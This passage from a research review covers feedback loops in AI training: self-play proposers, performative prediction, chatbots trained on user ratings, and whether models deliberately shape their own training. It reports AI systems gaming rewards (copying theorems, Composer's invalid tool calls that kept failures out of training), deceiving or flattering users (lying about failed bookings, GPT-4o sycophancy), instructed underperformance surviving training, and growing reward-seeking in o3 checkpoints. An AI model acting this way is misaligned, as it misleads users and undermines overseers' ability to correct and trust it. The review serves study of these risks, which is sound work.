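The reward is 1 if both would move the model in the same direction and 0 if the directions are unrelated. A task qualifies only if the solver sometimes solves it and sometimes fails.

In a repeat of Zhao and colleagues' coding set-up, with 32 mathematics problems as the reference, this raised average accuracy from 56.9 to 58.4 on coding and from 47.7 to 50.4 on mathematics, compared with their difficulty reward over three runs of each method. The coding gain is much larger than the variation between runs, but the mathematics scores varied by nearly 3 points, about as much as the gain. A single run with no proposer reward reached 48.0 on mathematics, slightly above the difficulty reward's average. Together with Zhao and colleagues' own test, this suggests that rewarding difficulty alone adds little to a good gate.

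In the first experiment, the proposer could not see the 32 reference problems, so it could not copy them. In a second experiment, on theorem proving, the proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the proof of that theorem served as the reference. Copying the theorem was the easiest way to match the reference proof's gradient. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies, many with only the names changed, whereas copying was below 1% with a plain difficulty reward. Multiplying the reward by one minus the word overlap with the original suppressed the copying. With that correction, the method solved as many target theorems as the difficulty reward did and used 40% less computing time, in one run of each.

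### What a gate cannot check

The copied theorems and the sorting tasks were valid, and the solver's proofs of the theorems were correct. A gate can check that a task has one definite answer, but it can't check whether learning to solve the task is useful.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied this in a setting with almost no room for wrong grades. Their solver writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 3,323 target theorems and had a separate copy, the proposer, write a simpler related theorem for each target that the solver had not yet proved. A third copy, the Guide, scored each new theorem for relevance to its target and for clarity. The proposer's reward is

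R = R_solve × R_guide

where R_solve is 1 − s, or zero if the solver failed every attempt or if the theorem was among the easiest 30% of the batch. R_guide is the Guide's score.

When the researchers removed the Guide and rewarded the proposer for difficulty alone, it drifted after about 4 million generated outputs. More than 80% of its theorems took the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10% of the targets, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver could prove many of these theorems, so it had more material to train on than with the Guide, but it proved fewer targets. Curves fitted to the two runs project that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it. This 1.6-point difference is modest, since the projections shift by about 1.1 points when the researchers drop half the data, but the version with the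 Guide was ahead throughout training.

The target theorems mattered more than the Guide. When the proposer saw no target and was rewarded only for difficulty, it again wrote plenty of hard, provable theorems, but the solver did no better on the targets than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Freezing the proposer avoided the drift, but the solver soon mastered everything the proposer tended to write and ran short of hard theorems. The full method had a projected limit 7% above that of ordinary reinforcement learning.

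The solver can also deprive the proposer of reward. When Bailey and colleagues trained their solver with a method related to GRPO, it became nearly deterministic and proved a given theorem either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning. The researchers avoided this by using a simpler update with no group baseline and training the solver only on problems it solved at most half the time.

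The Guide is a language model that judges the quality of the generated theorems. Bailey and colleagues had to rewrite its instructions after a long trial run so that it would mark down flaws they had noticed in the theorems. They then kept the Guide frozen. They expect that harder problems would need a Guide that learns, because useful stepping stones change as the solver improves. But training the Guide alongside the proposer would again let the agent's own training shift its grader.

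### How much the gate and the reward matter

Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate, not the reward, limits the stability of self-play. The effect sizes partly support this conclusion.

| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the gate (Pu and colleagues) | Accuracy on Python outputs | 71% | 0.2% |
| Rewarding the proposer for difficulty (Zhao and colleagues) | Average over nine benchmarks | 45.4 | 46.8 |
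| Rewarding gradient alignment instead of difficulty (*CompassPlay*) | Average over three coding benchmarks | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| Adding the Guide (Bailey and colleagues) | Projected share of theorems proved | 65.5% | 67.1% |
| Adding subtasks (Liu and colleagues) | Success in the science environment | 24.7% | 42.9% |

Removing the gate made the solver's performance collapse. With a gate in place, most changes to the reward made a difference of one or two points. The exception was the large gain from subtasks, which came partly from grading the solver more finely. A developer who has neither a gate nor a good reward should therefore build the gate first.

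How much a gate adds also depends on whether the environment allows ambiguous tasks. In Dennis and colleagues' mazes, an agent either reaches the goal or doesn't, so a gate would have none to catch. Changing the reward there raised success from 10% to 40% on one test maze. The invented language gave the same kind of protection to solvers graded on true outputs, but Python and most of the tasks people want agents to do offer no such protection.

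The length of training matters too. Judging by the settings Pu and colleagues list, their longest runs generated a little under a million outputs, while the proposer in Bailey and colleagues' experiment began to drift at around 4 million. A gate that looks sufficient in a short run may only have delayed the effects of a poor reward.

The claim that a strict gate is enough under every reward also rests on tests of only some kinds of reward. Pu and colleagues varied the source of the answer counted as correct when computing the proposer's and solver's rewards, but they always rewarded the proposer for the solver's failure. A program that returns its input unchanged runs without error and gives the same output twice, so their gate would always admit it. A proposer rewarded for the solver's success could therefore fill the training data with such programs.

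## What happens when the data come from people the agent influences?

A proof checker's verdict on a theorem doesn't depend on the agent's past actions, but people's responses may. An agent that recommends articles, answers questions or writes code for customers can change who uses it (covariate shift) and what its users want or believe (concept shift). A data gate doesn't protect against either change, because the resulting clicks and ratings are genuine.

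### A simulated news audience

Krueger and colleagues built a small simulation of a news service that contains both changes, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each step runs as follows:

1. A user arrives. Types with more loyalty to the service arrive more often.
2. The recommender, a small neural network, puts one type of article at the top of the page.
3. The user clicks on an article according to that user type's interests, and the network trains on predicting the click.
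4. The type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article.
5. The type's interest in the top article's topic rises slightly. The simulation then rescales its interests, so its other interests shrink.

The last two rules make drift unavoidable. Even a recommender that picked articles at random would strengthen interest in whatever it showed. Krueger and colleagues say they built the drift in and tested only whether an outer loop makes it faster or larger. They ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without population-based training. In this experiment, population-based training selected learners by accuracy every ten steps.

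With the outer loop, predictions became accurate sooner. The mix of users and their interests both changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single user type.

Below 60% accuracy, learners with the outer loop caused less drift than plain learners, but above 60% they caused more drift for the same accuracy. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the drift. But a narrow audience is also easier to predict, so high accuracy may partly result from the drift.

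Context swapping nearly fixed the problem in the unit tests, but it failed in this simulation, the one that most resembles a real product. It made no significant difference to the drift when combined with the outer loop, and without the outer loop it mainly slowed learning. The simulation does show that ranking recommenders by accuracy can speed up a drift that is already under way. It can't show how much real readers drift, and its creators call it extremely crude.

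### Retraining and steering

When data drift, developers usually retrain on fresh data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analyzed what this retraining leads to when the model itself causes the drift. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

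Suppose a video service forecasts that a user will watch θ hours a week and promotes videos accordingly. Higher forecasts lead to more viewing and make it more uniform, so that viewing has mean 1 + 0.5θ and variance 2 − 0.5θ, for forecasts from 0 to 4. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance:

(1 + 0.5θ − θ)² + 2 − 0.5θ = 3 − 1.5θ + 0.25θ²

| Forecast θ | Mean viewing | Squared bias | Variance | Loss | Next forecast after retraining |
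|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Retraining sets the new forecast to the mean of the latest data. Starting from 0, the next forecasts are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. At 2, viewing matches the forecast, so retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point.

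The lowest loss is at θ = 3, the performative optimum. Users then watch 2.5 hours on average, so the forecast is half an hour too high. This bias adds 0.25 to the loss, but the forecast also reduces the variance in users' viewing time from 1 to 0.5, so the total loss is 0.75 instead of 1.

Retraining would not stay at this optimum. On the data collected at θ = 3, the best forecast is 2.5, which would reduce the loss from 0.75 to 0.5. Once the service adopts that forecast, viewing changes again and the loss rises to about 0.81. Further rounds of retraining bring the forecast back to 2, and each one lowers the loss on the data already collected but raises the actual loss.

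In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) divide a new model's performance into learning and steering. Learning is how well the model does on the data that its predecessor produced. Steering is the further change in loss when people respond to the new model. In the example, moving from 2 to 3 raises the loss on the old data from 1 to 2, so the move is a mistake if judged by learning alone, but the users' response then lowers the loss to 0.75.

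This is the split between skill and mix from the first section, with users' tastes counted as part of the data.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proved that the only stable point of retraining can also be the point of highest loss. For example, suppose a forecast θ between −2 and 2 leads to viewing with a mean of 0.5θ, measured relative to some norm, and a variance of 2 − 0.5θ². Retraining halves the forecast each round, so it approaches 0, where the loss is 2. Every other forecast in the range has a lower loss, down to 1 at either end. Data collected at 0 don't show that other forecasts would do better, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers.

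Retraining doesn't always converge. It does in these examples because a one-hour change in the forecast moves mean viewing by only half an hour. If it moved viewing by more than an hour, successive forecasts would get further and further from the stable point. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives a general guarantee that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a minimum curvature) and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. The guarantee fails if any one of these conditions is missing. The loss of a large neural network is not convex in its parameters, so the guarantee doesn't cover language models.

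The training method determines whether a developer reaches the stable point or moves towards the optimum. *Performative Power* (2022) contrasts training on historical data, which only learns how people behave, with choosing a model by A/B test, which can also steer them. In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions and compares the results. If each group had time to respond, a test comparing the forecasts 2 and 3 would favour 3. An A/B test is therefore an outer loop like those in the second section, and it can reward steering even when the training is myopic.

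### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbot developers can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users for free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on such ratings from simulated users. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version of a model and trained it to produce more of what users liked. Their main model had 8 billion parameters and had already undergone safety training, yet it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and it told users that failed bookings had succeeded.

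Williams and colleagues then ran a therapy-like setting in which only 2% of users were willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in their background and behaved well with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity were no different from before training.

Much of this exploits a poor grader without shifting the data. In the therapy setting, each conversation had a single exchange, so the chatbot could not change the user before receiving its rating. Two other settings had longer conversations and came closer to steering users. In one, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, because simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues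 acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

In the booking setting, when a second model removed conversations with harmful replies from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings. It learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. This let it avoid reporting the failure, which users tended to rate badly. In the therapy setting, mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the benchmark scores.

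These experiments involved no real users, but OpenAI soon had a similar problem with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Its training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

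OpenAI's offline tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The episode shows that real users can reward a model for pleasing them and that such a model can pass an A/B test. OpenAI published no evidence that the update changed the users themselves.

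*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised case in which the developer has unlimited feedback, and finds that the bias is in users' preferences themselves. Modelling those preferences better would therefore not remove the problem.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in user ratings of Anthropic's Claude. The study searched 1.5 million conversations for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgments or personal decisions to the model. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more thumbs-up than average.

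### How users and models change each other

The share of such conversations in the rated set rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Different people may have begun giving feedback (covariate shift), users may have come to trust AI more (concept shift), or a new model may have behaved differently. Sharma and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart because the ratings came from a changing group of volunteers.

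*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when different people choose different models, using an experiment in which 1,884 Americans compared four AI systems. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid participants for accurate answers.

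To test what such sorting does to a model, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback. One model in each pair got 90% of its feedback from Democrats, and the other 90% from Republicans. Each pair then answered 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ most. The two models chose different answers on 12% to 41% of the questions, depending on the model family. In all five runs for each family, the average difference was in the expected political direction.

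The main experiment had no pairs of models trained on the same mix of feedback, so some of the disagreement could be random variation between training runs. A smaller experiment gives a rough idea of how much. A pair of very small models disagreed on 31.9% of the questions when trained with separate audiences, and on 3.8% when both received feedback from the general population. Each figure comes from one run. If the small model is typical, random variation accounts for only a minor part of the disagreement.

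Törnberg and colleagues then simulated the whole loop, with 5,000 users choosing among four models that learned from whoever chose them. Small initial differences between the models could grow, because each model attracted a different audience and then moved towards it. When the researchers randomly reassigned the feedback among the models, most of the divergence disappeared. Whether the differences grew also depended on how strongly users responded to political fit and how strongly the models responded to feedback, and plausible values for these lay on both sides of the threshold for growth. Nobody has yet shown that people switch models in response to differences that feedback created, so the whole loop remains a hypothesis.

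There is good evidence that models change how people speak. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that words ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common in podcasts and academic talks after ChatGPT's release. The underlying analysis, which covered about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 talks, attributes the rise to ChatGPT. The review also reports evidence that the overuse comes from training on human feedback. If so, a habit that the model learned in training has spread to people whose speech and ratings may train later models. The effect on word choice is clear, but it doesn't show that models change people's opinions as much.

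### Learning from live use

A model can learn from users' conversations without steering the users. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trained models on records of real conversations without ratings. The models became better at following instructions and lost no ability in mathematics, coding or general knowledge. The conversations had already taken place, so the model in training could not influence them. The risk of steering arises when the developer deploys the updated model and trains on the conversations that follow, or selects models by how users respond.

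Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) examined this risk for Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*. They trained a model to predict 39 signals of user behaviour, such as agreeing with the chatbot, writing long messages or returning within a few days. At each turn of a simulated conversation, the chatbot drafted four replies and sent the one with the best predicted signals. The researchers compared ten ways of weighting the signals on the same 1,500 conversation openings.

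Rewarding agreement alone raised predicted retention, the chance that a user returns, by 1.47 percentage points, which was 95% of the gain from a balanced mix of 26 signals. Signs of distress also became less common, by 2.9 points. But the simulated users wrote 2.4 fewer words per message, so Zhu and colleagues attribute the fall in distress to users disclosing less. A developer who tracked distress would have seen an apparent improvement in users' health. With the balanced mix, distress and message length hardly changed.

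Zhu and colleagues considered the agreement-only version unsafe to test on real users, so the finding about it comes only from simulation. They deployed a chatbot trained on the balanced mix in a three-week trial with about 6,700 users in each group. The share of users who came back after a day rose by 2.15 percentage points, and the share who came back after a week rose by 2.60 points. Real users also agreed with the chatbot more often, whereas in simulation every trained version with a clear effect on agreement had reduced it. The deployed chatbot was built on a different model, which may explain the discrepancy, but the discrepancy is still a reason for caution about the simulated results.

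Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the model, checks it on benchmarks and releases it. A cycle takes about five hours, so almost all the data come from the version being trained.

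In this process, Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which removed these hard cases from the training data and avoided the negative reward. The reports on dropped attempts discussed earlier did not document this behaviour. Cursor fixed the problem by including invalid calls as negative examples.

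Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it got no penalty for code it didn't write. The share of responses containing edits fell until the developers noticed and changed the reward. The data gate would have passed these responses, because a clarifying question is legitimate and often the right response.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to go unnoticed in live training, because real users complain when a model fails them. But complaints help only if they reach the training data, and the rule on broken calls kept them out. Cursor did not publish how often the broken calls occurred or a comparison run without the faulty rule, so the size of the effect is unknown.

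Cursor reported A/B tests of the live-trained Composer 1.5. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code. Random assignment means these gains didn't come from one version starting with easier users. But if Cursor measures the second figure per edit, a model that avoided risky edits would raise it without writing better code. The number of edits per request would show whether that had happened.

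## Does the agent have to intend it?

Composer made broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its training data. A person who did this would probably be doing it on purpose, but a model could pick up the habit without intending to, because the trainer penalized other kinds of failure and ignored this one. Composer could also have learned how its training worked and acted to influence it. Cursor's account fits both explanations.

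The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Counting broken calls as failures, as Cursor did, removes the cause if selection alone produced the habit. A model that broke its calls to avoid the penalty might look for another way to avoid it.

### Selection without a plan

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) showed that the same equation describes a language model in training. The population is the set of answers the model might give, and an answer is fit if a training update makes it more probable.

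Let z measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, for example 1 if the answer is short and 0 if it is long. Let ω, the relative fitness, be the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The change in the average trait is

Δ(average z) = Cov(ω, z) + E[ω Δz]

where E stands for the average over the model's answers before the update. The selection term, Cov(ω, z), is the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is positive if answers with the trait gain probability. The transmission term, E[ω Δz], covers changes in the trait of a given answer. It is zero for anything a reader can measure from the answer itself, since a short answer stays short whichever version of the model wrote it. To derive the equation, note that an answer's old probability times ω is its new probability, so the new average is E[ω z_new]. Subtracting the old average, and using the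 fact that ω averages 1, leaves the two terms.

Suppose an agent replies to the same customer request many times, and 40% of its replies are short. Short replies solve the problem 75% of the time and long ones 50%, and the reward depends only on whether the problem is solved. An update then makes every successful reply 10% more probable. Because probabilities sum to one, the unsuccessful replies become 15% less probable.

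| Reply | Share before | ω | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, solved | 30% | 1.10 | 33% |
| Short, not solved | 10% | 0.85 | 8.5% |
| Long, solved | 30% | 1.10 | 33% |
| Long, not solved | 30% | 0.85 | 25.5% |

The share of short replies rises from 40% to 41.5%, and the covariance is 0.415 − 0.40 = 0.015. Brevity spread because it was correlated with success, although it was not itself rewarded. Soubki and colleagues call such a trait a hitchhiker. If short replies also put off customers with complicated problems, those customers will write less often and the agent's data will become easier, even though the update did not include this effect and the agent did not consider it.

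When the trainer sets the mix of questions, ω averages 1 on each question separately, so selection acts only among answers to the same question. A habit that appears mostly on easy questions does not become more common because those questions are easy. If the agent affects which questions arrive, each question's share of the data can also change. The equation then applies to questions too, with the agent's score on a question as the trait and ω as the question's new share of the data divided by its old share.

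In an example from the first section, the score on hard cases rose from 0.2 to 0.6 while easy cases grew from half of the data to nine tenths. Easy cases then have an ω of 1.8 and hard ones an ω of 0.2. The selection term is 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.55 = 0.28, and the transmission term is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04. The selection term equals the gain from the change in mix, and the transmission term equals the gain from skill, weighted by the new mix. A drift towards easy data is therefore selection among cases.

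### Tests of the equation

Soubki and colleagues first trained a policy small enough that they could calculate its probabilities exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The actions varied in quality, and only quality affected the reward. The researchers also gave some actions a trait that had no effect on reward but was more common, or less common, among the good actions. The main result was that the trait still spread over 2,000 GRPO updates when it was more common among the good actions, and declined when it was less common. If no action had the trait, training could not change its level. The equation matched the measured curves, but this was guaranteed because it is an identity and every probability was known.

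Next they trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion on a separate set of 512 questions. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time (25% is chance with four options), or when there were none, a wrong suggestion had almost no effect by the end of training. The change estimated from the Price equation differed from the measured change by less than 0.033 in every condition. This is a less pure case of hitchhiking than the first, because following a good suggestion earns reward during training.

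A third experiment tracked 15 features, which are patterns of internal activity identified by a separate program, in a model with two billion parameters. During training on word problems, features initially associated with right answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. Most of the change happened in the first three to five updates, although accuracy kept improving afterwards. The correlation between the equation's predictions and the measured changes was 0.98. To keep the transmission term at zero, the researchers froze the layers they were measuring, which would seldom be practical in a real training run.

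Soubki and colleagues present the equation as a way to account for changes that have already happened, since ω is known only after the update. The equation also doesn't depend on why an answer gained probability. It would fit equally well whether the model deliberately promoted its own habits or didn't know it was in training, so a close fit is not evidence against intent.

The selection account assumes very little about the agent. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) represents the whole process by how often each action earns reward in each situation, leaving out the evaluator's identity and criteria. It also notes that selection continues after training, as when a customer gives the next job to the instance that completed the last one. Redwood Research's behavioural selection model extends the argument to patterns of thought. A pattern becomes more common to the extent that it causes behaviour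 that gets it selected, and its likelihood before training also matters. An intention to score well is one such pattern, so selection can also produce a model that intends to score well, as the other account describes.

### A model that acts on its training

Deliberate influence requires more of the model, which has to represent that it is in training, have some idea of what training will reinforce, and choose its actions partly for their effect on what it will become. In one form of this, called exploration hacking, a model that is aware of its training changes which behaviours it tries in order to influence the outcome. Jang and colleagues (2026) found that models built to do this could resist reinforcement learning, more easily on some tasks than on others.

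In Zhong (2026), *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, a small model chose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer, and GRPO trained on that number for 600 updates. In 30 runs the prompt told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself, and in another 30 it only asked for a score. All 60 runs ended with somewhat different personas, although they began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. If the original model had a settled idea of what to become, the runs that invited it to shape itself should have ended up alike. The runs probably diverged because the loop amplified chance differences. Zhong describes the work as a toy project, and it shows only that a model's power over its own reward can change the model greatly even when the model has no stable plan.

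### Training needs alternatives to choose between

Whether or not a model intends a behaviour, training can correct it directly only if the data contain alternatives. In the Price equation, a trait that every answer shares has no variance, so its covariance with fitness is zero. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives equations for reinforcement learning that resemble the replicator equation of evolutionary theory. In its simplest form, with two behaviours, that equation is

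rate of change of q = q(1 − q)d

where q is the share of one behaviour and d is its reward minus the other's. If d stays the same, a behaviour that makes up 99% of attempts changes about 25 times more slowly than one that makes up 50%. At 100% it does not change at all, however bad its reward.

GRPO has the same limit within a single group of attempts. It compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, so if every attempt gets the same reward, whether 1, 0 or −1, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

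Suppose a trainer gives −1 for a broken tool call and 0 for a wrong answer, and all eight attempts at a task break the call. The −1 penalty has no effect because every attempt scores the same as the average. If one of the eight makes a valid call and answers wrongly, the average is −0.875. Before division by the standard deviation, the wrong answer has an advantage of +0.875 and each broken call −0.125, so training begins to favour valid calls. If the agent makes a valid call in 1% of attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight will contain one. The model can still change in the other groups, because updates on other tasks may carry over and many trainers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which also affects the update.

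Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) describe five stages by which reinforcement learning removes an unwanted behaviour. Read as requirements on the trainer, they are:

1. **Opportunity.** The training cases include some on which the behaviour appears.
2. **Variation.** The agent sometimes does something else on those cases.
3. **Reward change.** Doing something else earns a different reward.
4. **Update.** The algorithm turns that difference into a change in the policy.
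5. **Generalisation.** The change carries over to cases outside the batch.

The behaviour can survive if any one stage fails, and Brown and colleagues stress that ordinary flaws in the set-up can cause any of them to fail. A shift in the data can break the first stage. For example, an agent that has driven away its difficult customers no longer meets anyone with whom it could learn to do better. A noisy grader weakens the third stage by hiding small differences in reward, and trainers who drop failed attempts weaken the fourth.

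The losses multiply. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at each of 100,000 questions, 1% of the questions bring out the behaviour, and the agent departs from it in 2% of its attempts at those questions. Of the 1,000 groups of attempts at those questions, about 15%, or 149, will contain an alternative. If the alternative earns a different reward in half of these, about 75 groups supply any correction, which is fewer than one in a thousand of all the groups.

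Brown and colleagues worked out these stages after a result that at first looked like successful resistance to training. They had instructed models in a debate game to underperform on certain questions, and the underperformance survived training. The models made many mistakes following the instruction, lost reward for underperforming, and received updates, so the first four stages were working. The failure was in generalisation. Improvement on the targeted questions normally carried over to the others, and vice versa, but this stopped when the models were trying to underperform. Since the instruction to try was enough even when the models followed it badly, the survival of a behaviour is poor evidence that a model skilfully protected it.

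### Does training make a model follow its grader?

A model that shapes its training on purpose must at least take its grader into account. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, defining reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't measure it, because a model that follows its grader behaves like one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

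The researchers therefore gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the Python language) and users prefer ordinary loops. The other set reverses the preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the measure is

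gap = share of comprehensions in the first copy − share in the second

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The test must name two parties with opposite wishes, because a model that reads only about the grader may infer that users want the same thing. In early trials that named only one party, this inference made the results useless.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the model it was trained from already did. A single positive gap is therefore weaker evidence than a gap that grows during training.

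The gap grew across four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, which the researchers took from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, it rose when the grader was one of the two parties in conflict and changed little when the conflict was between other parties. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets, and results were mixed on the other two.

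They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

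A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues examined whether the rise occurred because later checkpoints absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and found that neither explanation accounted for it.

Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in an open model with 120 billion parameters, but only from 2 to 15 in another model, Kimi K2.5. Cheating and reward-seeking can also occur separately. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped, a habit that requires no thought about the grader.

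The internal activity of other models provides similar evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, so some of the reward depended on that representation.

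*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no increase in siding with the grader. Reinforcement learning did make Olmo models remark more often that they might be undergoing a test. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) cites work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute comparing two versions that differed only in that the later one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. The later version made such remarks about twice as often. Bharadwaj and Kirk also measured the remarks at checkpoints throughout training. They became more common during training on example answers, fell sharply during training on preferences between answers, and increased again with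 reinforcement learning. A model can therefore become better at noticing tests without becoming more inclined to serve the grader.

The post *Physics of RL* offers a possible reason for the difference between o3 and Olmo. It uses a toy mathematical model to compare reasoning about the grader with skills specific to each task. Suppose practice in one environment improves a skill by one unit there and by a fraction c of a unit in every other environment. Training in N environments in parallel then improves the skill by 1 + (N − 1)c units. If c is 0.5 for reasoning about the grader and 0.05 for a task-specific skill, both improve by one unit in a single environment, but with 20 environments the first improves by 10.5 units and the second by 1.95. *Physics of RL* concludes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, but calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic.

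Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduced a more formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it across several training pipelines. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. The result for Olmo would fit if its training was shorter or less varied than o3's, or if the invented documents had less influence on it, but nobody seems to have tested either possibility.

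The argument from variety applies to dropped attempts too. A rule that discards attempts with broken calls usually covers every task in a training run, so an agent can keep a failed attempt at any task from counting by breaking a call. Selection could therefore favour breaking calls even if the agent never reasons about the grader.

### What the evidence can tell apart

Counting how often a behaviour occurs doesn't show whether a model intends it. Both explanations of Composer predict that broken calls become more common while the trainer ignores them. The invented documents are a better test because they change a model's beliefs but not its rewards. A habit that involves no representation of the grader should not change when the model's beliefs about the grader do. The behaviour of the late o3 checkpoints did change, so habit alone does not explain it.

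These experiments don't show why a model follows its grader. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect some other goal. Redwood Research describes reward-seeking as one of several related motivations that do equally well in training, and a model with another of them could show the same gap.

Following the grader is also different from trying to influence later training. Composer got a negative reward for a failed task and none for a broken call, so a model that cared only about its score on the current task would have a reason to break the call. The evidence described here for deliberate influence over later training comes from models that researchers built or instructed to attempt it. One informative test for Composer would keep the training rule fixed and change only what the model believes about it. If the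 model made more broken calls when it believed that trainers discard them, habit could not be the whole explanation, but the model might still only be trying to improve its score on the current task.

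## Can feedback be separated from what the agent chooses to do?

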